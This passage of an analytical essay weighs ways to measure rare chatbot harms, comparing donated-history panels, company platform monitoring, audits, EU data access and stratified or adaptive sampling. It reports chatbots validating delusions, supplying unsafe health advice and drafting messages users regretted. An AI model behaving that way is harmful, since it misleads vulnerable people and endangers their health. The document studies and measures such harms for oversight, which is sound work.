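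Before the upload, a program on the member's own device removes names, email addresses and other direct identifiers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that no program can reliably remove everything that might identify someone, since people describe their workplaces, relatives and life events. They therefore published labels for each conversation but not the text. Removing more would protect members better but make some harms impossible to study. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes Dona, a data donation tool that records who messaged whom but discards the words. Researchers could not find delusion reinforcement in such data. A program could instead search for known harms on the device and upload only the suspicious passages, but researchers could not later search the full conversations for harms that nobody had named at the time.

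Language models do most of the classification, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of conversations, and researchers check a small sample by hand. In a standing panel, a reviewer would then read the flagged conversations, and a clinician would interview the members who had them, along with some members who had not been flagged. Morrin and colleagues suggest asking people how certain they feel, whether they would still consider contrary evidence, how agitated they are, how strongly they want to continue, and how they sleep that night.

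Reviewers might find a conversation that shows a member in danger. In a one-off donation study, that conversation may be months old. A standing panel would sometimes find it in time to help, so its organisers would need to decide in advance who calls whom. Any help they gave would also change the outcome they were trying to measure.

People sometimes use chatbots to answer surveys, so answers to the follow-up questions may be unreliable. Sehgal and colleagues matched ChatGPT histories with records of 712,930 submissions to studies on Prolific, and found that ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of them. In more than half of those submissions, ChatGPT answered questions about the person's own attitudes, preferences or evaluations. One percent is low for most surveys, but it is 14 times the share of users affected in the running example. An answer written with a chatbot's help isn't necessarily a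 false report of harm, but a panel should confirm reported cases in an interview.

A panel pays its members for each item or completed upload, or gives them something else of value. *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) gives donors an immediate report on their own chatbot use, in the style of the yearly summaries that music services send to listeners. Such a report is a cheap incentive, but in a standing panel it might change the habits under study.

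### What donated conversations have revealed

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) is the study closest to a safety panel. It uses the complete chat histories of 1,252 donors in four countries, a total of 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, of which 15,555 were about health. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, graded ChatGPT's replies for safety from 1 to 7, and a conversation counted as high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or less.

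About one in five health conversations were high-risk, ranging from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. In one of these, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for an infant exposed to the disease. In another, it offered itself as the main support for a person in severe, long-term mental distress.

The share of people affected was much higher than the share of conversations. Of the 754 donors who had discussed health, about 57% had received at least one high-risk reply, which is about 35% of all 1,252 donors. A sample of conversations not linked by user would have shown the one-in-five figure but not how many people had received such replies.

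The histories also changed the grades. For 5,657 conversations, the researchers could build a profile of the user's health from earlier chats. When they gave the grading model this profile and asked whether the reply was safe for that person, the high-risk share rose from 29.3% to 44.9%. In one case, ChatGPT recommended heavy weightlifting, which seemed nearly harmless until the profile showed that the user had had surgery on the small intestine. In India, conversations about emotional wellbeing became the riskiest kind, and their high-risk share rose from 40.7% to 61.7%.

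Some of this increase could come from the new instructions, which told the grading model to look for vulnerabilities and let it adjust the overall score for them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked three component scores whose grading rules had not changed: the likelihood of harm, its severity, and the adequacy of warnings. All three moved towards greater risk in every country. The adjustment rule therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase, although a model told to look for vulnerabilities may also grade more cautiously.

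Because the same people stayed in the data as ChatGPT changed, the researchers could compare versions within users. The 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health received high-risk replies in 19.0% of conversations with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1. They may have asked different questions at different times, but a different set of users can't explain the increase.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella call their method a workable prototype for monitoring chatbots after release, comparable to the monitoring of medicines after approval. Their study shows that researchers can collect and grade chat histories without a company's help. But it measures risky replies, and the researchers did not learn whether anyone followed the advice or became ill. Donors uploaded their histories once, for pay, and may differ from people who would refuse. A standing panel would have to add follow-up,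 which is its distinctive feature.

### What panels of the present size can measure

In any one week, a panel of 1,252 people would include an expected 0.9 cases of the harm in the running example, with a 42% chance of including none. Using a year of history from each person would raise the expected number to about five if episodes lasted ten weeks on average, but would not change it if the same users were affected all year.

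The number of conversations looks more promising. At Sharma and colleagues' rate of 0.076% for severe reality distortion potential, 202,590 donated conversations would contain about 154 cases, enough to study how they develop. They would be much less useful for estimating how common the problem is, because each donor contributed 162 conversations on average. If conversations from the same donor had a correlation of 0.1, the illustrative value used earlier, the collection would be equivalent to about 11,800 independent conversations, with nine cases among them.

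Sehgal and colleagues' data show how large this loss can be. Their estimate that 1% of submissions were AI-assisted has a 95% confidence interval from 0.72% to 1.32%. If all 712,930 submissions had been independent, the interval would have extended only about 0.02 percentage points either side of the estimate. The actual estimate was about as precise as one from 4,200 independent submissions. Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, so including or missing a few such people would have changed the result considerably. A donation study could have the same problem if delusion reinforcement is as concentrated in a few users.

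The table gives the limits for panels of different sizes, assuming a random sample and a perfect detector. The last two columns refer to the share of members affected during the period the researchers choose.

| Panel size | Expected weekly cases at 0.07% | Chance of no case in a week | Lowest rate with a 95% chance of one case | Lowest rate measurable to within 20% either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
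| 300 | 0.2 | 81% | 1% | 24% |
| 1,252 | 0.9 | 42% | 0.24% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 7 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 21 | practically zero | 0.01% | 0.3% |

Panels of the current size can therefore measure common risks, such as unsafe health advice, and changes in how people use chatbots. They may also find individual examples of rarer harms, but they cannot measure weekly rates of delusion reinforcement or show that it is twice as common with one chatbot as with another. Even a panel of 30,000 would be too small to measure a weekly rate of 0.07% to within a fifth, although it would provide about 21 cases a week for interviews.

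### What a larger panel would cost

Karnam and colleagues paid donors $2 for a survey, $5 for their conversations, $3 for other files, $1 for shared conversations, and $1 for their feedback on ChatGPT's replies. A donor could earn $7 for the essentials or $12 for everything. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), 36 American undergraduates received up to $20 each for a full ChatGPT history. The table multiplies these rates by the size of the panel.

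| Payment to each member | 10,000 members | 30,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| $7 once, for a survey and conversations | $70,000 | $210,000 |
| $12 once, for every item | $120,000 | $360,000 |
| $20 once, for a full history | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| $7 every month for a year | $840,000 | $2.52 million |

At $7 per donated history, researchers would pay about $10,000 for every member affected in a given week. These sums leave out the recruitment website's fees, secure storage, classification and clinicians' time. Researchers could save money by collecting histories every three months instead of monthly, since each export also covers the weeks in between, but they would find out about a crisis too late to ask about it while it was happening.

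Members who leave would add to the cost. In *Living with AI Companions*, 37.1% of the original 1,182 participants completed the follow-up, although it paid $10 and the first survey had paid $4. When Sehgal and colleagues asked 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories for additional records, 55% supplied them. At these rates, a panel would need to start with between 18,000 and 27,000 people to have 10,000 in its second round.

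Finding enough people may be harder than paying them. Sehgal and colleagues screened 4,600 people, of whom 2,884 were eligible and 767 became donors. At the same rate, researchers would have to screen about 60,000 people to recruit 10,000 donors and 180,000 to recruit 30,000. The team counted about 168,000 active workers on Prolific across the United States, Britain and Canada. A panel of 30,000 would therefore need either several sources of recruits or a much larger share of people to agree to donate, which better pay might achieve.

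The Center for Humane Technology looks to larger projects in medicine as models. One is UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million volunteers and lets approved researchers anywhere study the data. A chatbot panel of that size would have about 350 cases a week in the running example, enough to measure the rate to within about 10%. Another model is the FDA's Sentinel System, in which hospitals and insurers keep their own records and return only the answers to researchers' queries. People might be more willing to join a panel if their conversations stayed on their own devices and researchers received only the answers to their queries. In August 2026 the Center was still asking researchers what data they needed and had not proposed a panel size.

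## The case for monitoring a whole platform

Measuring a weekly rate of 0.07% to within a fifth of its value takes about 137,000 users. At $7 each, a research group would pay about $960,000 for one round of donated histories, if it could find that many donors. OpenAI could examine the same number of users without enrolling anyone, by sampling one in every 5,800 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. When a harm affects one user in thousands, only the company has enough conversations to measure it precisely and to keep measuring it.

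The company can also use much larger samples. One percent of ChatGPT's weekly users is 8 million people, who would include about 5,600 cases in the running example. Chance would then shift the estimate by less than 3% either way, and the company could split the cases by country, topic or model and still have enough to compare. It could draw a new sample every day, whereas a panel might collect its members' histories every few months.

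The company knows which model wrote each reply and can decide which model each user gets. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns users to two versions, so the groups differ only by chance at the start. Outside researchers who compare two chatbots can't assign users this way.

Scanning also finds people who are unlikely to complain. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations that Claude users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it gave a higher share of thumbs up than users in general. Because they were satisfied, they would have had little reason to report harm or join a study about it.

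People can't scan a whole platform by hand. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

### What OpenAI has counted

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of distress. The last column applies them to 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
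|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users show more than one of these signs, so the rows can't be added to get a total. In the second row, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI says all these figures are initial estimates that may change materially.

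All three count signs in users, not harm done by replies. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and ChatGPT answers that no aircraft can do so and suggests talking to a doctor or a friend. That user would count towards the 0.07% even though the reply was good. The figure may also leave out people ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI has a category for isolated delusions, but the 0.07% covers only possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Someone who calmly comes to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that they have overturned modern physics might not be counted.

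OpenAI estimated that, compared with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, the October version gave about 65% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards in conversations about mental health or self-harm, and about 80% fewer in conversations about emotional reliance. But it did not publish how common such replies had been in ordinary use. The 65% fall could be from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many distressed users received a bad reply.

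Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release updated data within six months to a year. No newer estimate of the share of affected users seems to have appeared, although the number of users has grown. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts it at more than 900 million a week. At the old rate, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. According to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026), OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026.

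Most of OpenAI's later evidence concerns replies. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports early A/B tests in which both models seemed to produce slightly fewer undesired replies about mental health than their predecessors, but with low statistical confidence. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, GPT-5.1 Instant gave acceptable replies in 88.3% of cases, compared with 94.4% for its predecessor. Such tests often use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. A company that relied on them alone might draw the wrong conclusion about ordinary use, which is a good reason to measure real traffic as well.

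OpenAI attributes its wide margins of error to the rarity of bad replies and the small size of the tests. Williams and colleagues found unacceptable mental-health content in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies from a later model, GPT-5.4. By the formula for comparing two rates, OpenAI would need about 6.8 million replies from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall from that rate, and more if some users received several replies. Each set of replies would be less than 1% of a week's traffic, even if every user sent only one message. But a company may not want to give an untested model to that many people, so precise comparisons usually have to wait until after release.

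Simulating a release on past conversations can fill part of this gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of the new model's replies might break the company's harassment policy before other safeguards take effect. OpenAI acknowledges that these estimates are sometimes significantly biased; they are better at predicting the direction of a change. In an earlier test on GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues examined the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The simulation had predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a forecast based on difficult prompts.

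OpenAI reports that live tests of a smaller model, GPT-5.5 Instant, showed no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. Readers would need the number of replies to know how large an increase the tests could have missed.

### How Anthropic's study worked

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often Claude might lead users to false beliefs, to moral judgements that were not their own, or to actions that went against their values. Language models read the conversations in four stages, and no researcher read a user's conversation without permission.

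In the first stage, a small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. In a check, it kept almost 90% of the conversations that the researchers would have kept.

In the second stage, a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the severity of the remaining conversations. Reality distortion potential was rated mild if Claude failed to correct a minor error, such as a wrong statistic, moderate if it validated a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. The larger model also rated circumstances that might make harm more likely, including the user's vulnerability and attachment to Claude. If it rated the potential moderate or severe, it checked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as the user expressing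 regret or acting on a false belief.

The third stage produced a short description of how Claude and the user had behaved in each relevant conversation. In the fourth, software grouped similar descriptions and a model summarised each group. About 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential became 132 groups, averaging about 55 conversations each. The researchers could then study patterns without seeing what any one person had written.

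This last stage helps interpret the severe grade, which doesn't separate responses that confirm delusions from those that invent facts. The groups suggest that agreement was much more common than invention, although they also include moderate cases. In most groups, the potential for distortion grew as the conversation went on.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rate of severe potential for distortion was about 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%). In 0.018%, there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. The researchers found no signs of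 actual distortion of moral judgements, but did not conclude that none had occurred.

The rates differed greatly by topic. The table uses the approximate values in Anthropic's chart and combines all three kinds of distortion.

| Topic | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | 9.5% | 0.57% |
| Society and culture | 6.2% | 0.65% |
| Healthcare and wellness | 5.6% | 0.34% |
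| Legal and government | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Software development | near 0% | under 0.1% |

The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for potential, with about 8% for relationships and roughly 5% for society and for healthcare. In both versions, the topics with the highest rates are uncommon. Software development accounted for about 40% of conversations, and each of the other four topics for less than 8%. A platform's overall rate can therefore fall because more programmers join, even if people who ask about their relationships are no safer.

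### The same study with 10,000 conversations

Sharma and colleagues calculated their intervals with the Wilson method, which works better than the usual formula when cases are few. For k cases among n conversations, when cases are rare, the limits are approximately:

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k + 0.96)) / n

A sample of 10,000 conversations would be expected to contain about five with signs of actual reality distortion. Putting k = 5 into the formula gives an interval from 0.02% to 0.12%. The upper limit is more than five times the lower one, whereas in the real study it was only about 16% higher.

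| Finding | Cases in 1.5 million | 95% interval | Cases in 10,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 1,140 | 0.072% to 0.081% | 8 | 0.04% to 0.16% |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 720 | 0.045% to 0.052% | 5 | 0.02% to 0.12% |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 270 | 0.016% to 0.021% | 2 | 0.005% to 0.07% |

With the smaller sample of 10,000 conversations, the researchers could not have told whether actual distortion of beliefs was more common than actual distortion of actions. The sample would also have been too small to break down by topic. For example, fewer than 800 of the conversations would have been about relationships, and fewer than five of those would have shown signs of actual distortion.

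The narrow intervals in the full study can give readers too much confidence, though, because they account only for sampling error. If the screening stage missed a tenth of the severe conversations, the true rate of severe potential would be about 0.084% instead of 0.076%, which is outside the interval. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. Past a certain sample size, detector errors matter more than chance, and sampling another million conversations won't reduce them.

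### Slow escalation and unseen outcomes

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately to protect privacy. A user might open a new chat every morning and spend ten minutes on the same conspiracy theory. Each chat might seem mild at worst, even if the user has stopped leaving the house by the end of the month. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time.

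Companies can connect a user's conversations. OpenAI must already link messages to accounts to report figures as a share of weekly users. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further step called safety summaries. When a conversation contains signs of serious danger, a specially trained model writes a short factual note. ChatGPT can consult the note in a later conversation, where a request that looks harmless may mean something different given the earlier one.

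In OpenAI's tests of risk spread over several conversations, the notes improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Graders gave the notes an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI designed the tests to be hard, so the gains don't show how often the notes help in ordinary use.

The notes are also meant to guide replies, not to count cases. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI does not mention delusions. The company keeps the notes only for a limited time, which protects users but would make it hard to follow a delusion that develops over six months. To measure slow escalation, it would have to keep sensitive notes on more people for longer. Some users would reasonably object, particularly since nobody asked them to consent to a study.

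Longer records would still not show what happened to people who stopped using the platform. Anthropic suggests that future studies add user interviews, analysis of several sessions and randomised trials. A company could, for instance, invite a random sample of flagged and unflagged users to an interview and ask to see their medical records. The company would then be recruiting a small panel from a very large platform, and the sickest users might well refuse.

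### Checking the company's numbers

Outsiders can't repeat any of these measurements, because they don't have the conversations. Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, has pointed out that companies will be more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Raicu quotes him in *About Chatbot Psychosis* and notes that OpenAI used the subtitle of its October post to advertise a 65–80% reduction in poor replies.

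The company has a conflict of interest in deciding what to publish, what counts as a case and what counts as a good reply. It may also use one of its own models to do the grading, as in Anthropic's study, where Claude rated Claude's replies.

Companies sometimes publish unwelcome results. Anthropic reported that the potential for distortion seemed to be increasing, and that users liked the conversations in which it occurred. These disclosures make it harder to dismiss the whole study as public relations, but they don't show what other companies have measured and not published. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* lists basic facts missing about OpenAI's alerts to parents, such as how long they take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one.

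Changing definitions are a separate problem that affects even honest companies. OpenAI's August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 again warns against comparing new scores with those in earlier reports, because its policies, graders and data change over time. A company can show how much of a change in scores comes from the detector by running the old and new versions on the same conversations for a few weeks and publishing both results.

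It has to do this when it changes the detector, because it may not keep the older conversations. When Sharma and colleagues wanted to look back over a year, Anthropic had already deleted most of the ordinary data, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps for longer. Moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common, particularly from about June 2025. But the users who give ratings may have changed over the year, so the researchers could not say whether the increase was real or what had caused it.

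An outside auditor could deal with much of the distrust. The auditor would need to draw the random sample, or at least watch the company draw it, and have independent clinicians label some of the conversations. The auditor could also open test accounts, hold conversations that ought to count as cases, and check whether the company's system flagged them. Such an audit would not require publishing anyone's conversations. It would fail if the company could choose the auditor and withhold the results.

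### Sending questions to the data

Another way to get independent answers is to let outsiders ask the questions while the company keeps the data. The FDA's Sentinel System does this for medicines. It draws on the records of very large populations instead of a few chosen sites, so despite its name it is not sentinel surveillance in the sense used here. Congress ordered the FDA to build such a system in 2007, after several scandals over drugs already on the market.

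Participating insurers and health systems convert their records to a common format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre writes a program and sends it to each of them. They run it on their own computers and return mainly summary results, such as how many people took a drug and how many of them then had a stroke.

The blood thinner dabigatran shows what this adds. After approving it in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding but could not tell from them whether dabigatran was more dangerous than the older drug, warfarin. In 2012 it used the pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of both drugs and found no higher rate of bleeding with dabigatran. This comparison was quick and useful but not conclusive, since a later FDA study of older patients did find more bleeding in the stomach and gut with dabigatran, along with fewer strokes.

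For chatbots, a regulator or university could write one definition of delusion reinforcement and one set of instructions for a detector. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would each run the detector on a random sample of users and report the number of cases by week and model. The results would be much easier to compare than today's figures. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions and rating scales so that others can make such comparisons.

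An insurer has no particular reason to make a drug look safe, but a chatbot company would be running the query on its own product, so someone would have to verify that the company used the right program on complete data. Insurers also have records of both the drug and the illness that followed, whereas chatbot companies have only the conversations. To match what insurers can do, chatbot accounts would have to be linked to health records, which would need consent or a new law.

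### Access under European law

In the European Union, researchers are about to gain a legal route to some of the data. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated this way, according to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026).

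OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess and reduce several kinds of risk. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists harm to users' physical and mental well-being as one of them. The company must also undergo independent audits. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 6% of global revenue.

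Article 40 of the law lets vetted researchers request internal data to study the risks a service creates and whether the company's countermeasures work. Other researchers have a right only to the service's public data, which is of little use here because chatbot conversations are private.

It is still unclear how far these rights extend. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, and many conversations never involve a web search. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and say it is an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function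 itself. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine, which would require OpenAI to assess the chat function's risks too.

A user can discuss a plot against them for hours without ChatGPT once searching the web. If the law covers only search, OpenAI could therefore refuse to hand over the conversations that researchers most need to study delusion reinforcement. The designation also gives researchers no access to conversations with Claude or any other chatbot.

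AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites. Private conversations about mental health are far more sensitive than click data, so researchers might have a better chance of approval if they asked OpenAI to run a query and return only the counts.

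## The case for sampling where risk is concentrated

Researchers who recruit 10,000 users at random spend most of their money on people in little danger. In the running example, about 9,993 of them show no harm in a given week. A company that scans its own platform can accept this, because scanning another million conversations costs it little. An outside group that pays every panel member, and wants clinicians to interview some of them, has good reason to recruit people who are more likely to be harmed.

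Suppose that 2% of users have 60% of the cases. They might be people with early signs of psychosis, or people who talk to a chatbot through most of the night. The weekly rate in this high-risk group is then 0.6 × 0.07% / 0.02, or 2.1%. For everyone else it is 0.4 × 0.07% / 0.98, or about 0.029%, which is one user in 3,500.

A random panel of 10,000 would include about 200 high-risk users, who would have four of the seven expected cases. If researchers recruited only high-risk users, they would need far fewer people for every aim.

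| Aim | Random users | High-risk users only |
|---|---|---|
| See at least one case (95% chance) | 4,280 | 140 |
| See at least ten cases (95% chance) | 22,400 | 750 |
| Measure the group's rate to within 20% either way | 137,000 | 4,480 |
| Tell the rate from double that rate (80% power), per group | 33,600 | 1,080 |

A high-risk panel of 10,000 is large enough for all four aims. It would have about 210 cases a week, as many as a random panel of 300,000. At $7 per donated history, researchers would pay about $330 for each affected member, compared with $10,000 in the random panel.

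The figures of 2% and 60% are illustrative, because nobody has measured how strongly delusion reinforcement clusters among users. It clearly clusters to some extent. In Claude conversations, for example, the potential for distortion varied greatly by topic. If the same 2% of users had only 20% of the cases, their rate would be 0.7%, and researchers would need about 430 of them to see one case. That is three times as many as before but still a tenth of the random panel.

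### Getting back to a rate for all users

The remaining 40% of cases, or 224,000 people among 800 million weekly users, are outside the high-risk group, so a panel of high-risk users would not include any of them. This omission is a serious problem for estimating the rate among all users, but a minor one for studying how delusional conversations develop or which of two chatbots is worse for vulnerable people.

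Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the population into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. Researchers then weight each case by 1 divided by the user's chance of selection, which is the number of users that case represents. The result, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, is correct on average however unequal the chances were, as long as researchers know them and none was zero.

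Suppose a panel has 5,000 members from the high-risk group and 5,000 from everyone else. Each high-risk member represents 3,200 users, and each of the others represents 156,800. In a week, the panel would have about 105 cases in the high-risk group, representing 336,000 users, and one or two outside it, or quite often none. The estimate for the whole population would be 0.042% with no cases outside the group, 0.062% with one and 0.081% with two, so it would vary more with the number of cases outside the group than with the number inside it.

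The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the best way to divide a sample in 1934. If interviews cost the same in every stratum, the number of people to take from stratum h is:

n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_k S_k

Here n is the total sample, N_h is the number of people in the stratum, and S_h is the standard deviation of the measured outcome in that stratum. The sum runs over all strata. For a harm that is either present or absent, S_h is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the rate in that stratum. Larger strata therefore get more of the sample, as do strata where the harm is more common. In the example, the high-risk group should get about 15% of the sample, although it has 2% of the users.

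The table compares four ways to divide a panel of 10,000. The margins are rough because few cases come from outside the high-risk group.

| High-risk members and others | Weekly cases in the high-risk group | Weekly cases outside it | 95% margin on the rate for all users | Random panel with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 9,800 (random sample) | 4.2 | 2.8 | ±74% | 10,000 |
| 1,480 and 8,520 (Neyman) | 31 | 2.4 | ±54% | 18,500 |
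| 5,000 and 5,000 | 105 | 1.4 | ±67% | 12,400 |
| 9,000 and 1,000 | 189 | 0.3 | ±147% | 2,500 |

The last panel has the most cases but by far the least precise estimate, with a design effect of almost 4. Even with Neyman's division, measuring the overall rate to within a fifth takes about 74,000 people, down from 137,000. Sampling where risk is concentrated reduces the number of people needed to see a case by 97%, but it reduces the number needed to measure how common the harm is by less than half.

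Neyman's formula also requires a rough estimate of the rate in each stratum before the study begins. Researchers can get one from a first round of sampling, then assign the rest of the sample to the strata where cases appeared. Thompson warns in *Adaptive Sampling in Behavioral Surveys* that the usual stratified estimate is then biased. A stratum that happened to have no cases in the first round would get few people in the second, so its estimated rate would tend to stay at zero even if the true rate were higher. Statisticians have developed unbiased methods for this design.

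### A cheap screen first

Researchers don't know in advance which users are at high risk, so they have to find them. Psychiatric surveys often do this in two phases. Everyone completes a cheap questionnaire, and a clinician then interviews a smaller number. *Feasibility and acceptability of a two-phase survey* explains that diagnostic interviews with a whole population would be too expensive.

*Lifetime Prevalence and Correlates of Schizophrenia and Other Psychotic Disorders in Singapore* recommends the design for fairly uncommon conditions. The study screened people with yes-or-no questions about six symptoms, including hearing voices and believing that others were persecuting them or controlling their thoughts. Clinicians then conducted interviews to get a more accurate estimate.

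A survey in the Chinese city of Tianjin concentrated its interviews on people at high risk while still covering the rest of the population. According to *Help-seeking behaviors among Chinese people with mental disorders*, 11,748 adults answered a general health questionnaire, which put 23.0% of them at high risk of a mental disorder, 20.4% at moderate risk and 56.6% at low risk. The researchers selected everyone at high risk for an interview, plus a random 45.7% of those at moderate risk and 11.5% of those at low risk. This meant they completed 4,438 interviews instead of nearly 12,000. Because they knew each person's chance of selection, they could count each low-risk interview about 8.7 times and each moderate-risk one about 2.2 times.

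Weights this large are acceptable when a condition is common. In Tianjin, 1,759 of the people interviewed had at least one disorder, so no single interview could change the result much. For a harm as rare as delusion reinforcement, the weights have to be much more unequal. In the panel split evenly between the two groups, a case from outside the high-risk group counts 49 times as much as one from inside it.

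Researchers can also avoid a sharp cut-off between high and low risk. *Study protocol*, a plan to measure autism among psychiatric inpatients, makes the chance of an interview depend on the patient's questionnaire score. It acknowledges that a design with several phases relies heavily on the accuracy of the first.

For chatbots, the first phase could be a short survey about sleep, hours of use and unusual beliefs. This saves money only if the survey is cheap enough, because only one user in 50 is in the high-risk group. Researchers would have to screen about 7,100 people to find the 140 they need to see one case, while a random panel would need only 4,280 people. At Karnam and colleagues' rates of $2 for a survey and $5 for a set of conversations, the two-phase study would cost about $15,000 and the random panel about $21,000. The saving would be much larger if each person whose conversations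 were collected also needed an hour with a clinician. If the survey cost as much as the conversations, the two-phase study would cost more than the random panel.

A company can screen far more cheaply, as Sharma and colleagues did with the small model in the first stage of their study.

### Following one case to the next

Sometimes researchers don't know in advance where the cases are. Thompson describes a national survey of sexual behaviour in the United States, prompted largely by concern about AIDS. Only six of the 3,432 respondents reported having tested positive for HIV.

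Researchers can find more cases with adaptive cluster sampling. They start with a random sample, and whenever they find a case, they also examine its neighbours. If a neighbour is a case too, they examine its neighbours, and continue until they find no more. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989) illustrates this with a map of 400 squares on which objects, such as animals, lie in a few clusters. Adding the neighbours of every occupied square found increased the sample from ten random squares to 45.

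A simple average of those 45 squares would be far too high. Thompson therefore treats each connected group of occupied squares as one network and calculates the chance that the first random sample would include any part of it. If a network has m of the N squares, and researchers draw n squares at random with replacement, this chance is:

1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ

Dividing the network's total by its chance of being sampled gives an estimate that is correct on average. Large networks are more likely to be sampled, so they get less weight.

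On a map where only nine of the 400 squares contained any objects, the method was between 2.8 and 13.9 times as efficient as random sampling for the same expected number of squares examined. The gains were largest with the largest first samples. But much of the gain came from finding extreme squares. Two of the nine had more than 80 objects each, while some of their neighbours had one or two.

On another map, Thompson recorded only whether each square was occupied. With small first samples, the adaptive method's variance was almost twice that of random sampling. It matched random sampling only when the first sample reached about 50 squares, an eighth of the map.

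That second result applies to a count of affected users, since each user either shows the harm or doesn't. An eighth of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 100 million people, so with any realistic panel, the adaptive method can find more cases to study but can't measure the rate more precisely.

It also needs neighbours who are more likely than strangers to be cases. For an infection, these are the patient's close contacts. Two people with chatbot-related delusions may have no connection unless they met in an online group about their beliefs. The user's own history is a more promising neighbourhood. Researchers could sample conversations at random and, when one contained delusion reinforcement, read that user's other conversations. Someone with 20 such conversations would be about 20 times as likely to enter a small sample as someone with one, and Thompson's weighting would correct for this.

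Researchers can decide where to look further by asking about something other than the harm itself. For surveys of drug use, Thompson suggests asking about something less sensitive, such as smoking. A chatbot study could follow up everyone who reports chatting through the night.

### Clinics as sentinels

Psychiatric clinics already bring together people at high risk, and their staff can diagnose psychosis. According to Psychiatric News, clinicians at Vanderbilt searched their records after noticing more patients with delusions about AI. Their study appeared in JAMA Psychiatry in October 2026.

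Researchers started with more than 578,000 visits and narrowed them to 187 visits by 73 patients, according to a Russian account of the research (Лищук, 2026, *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*). The 28 patients with AI psychosis were 0.013% of everyone who had received mental health care at the centre.

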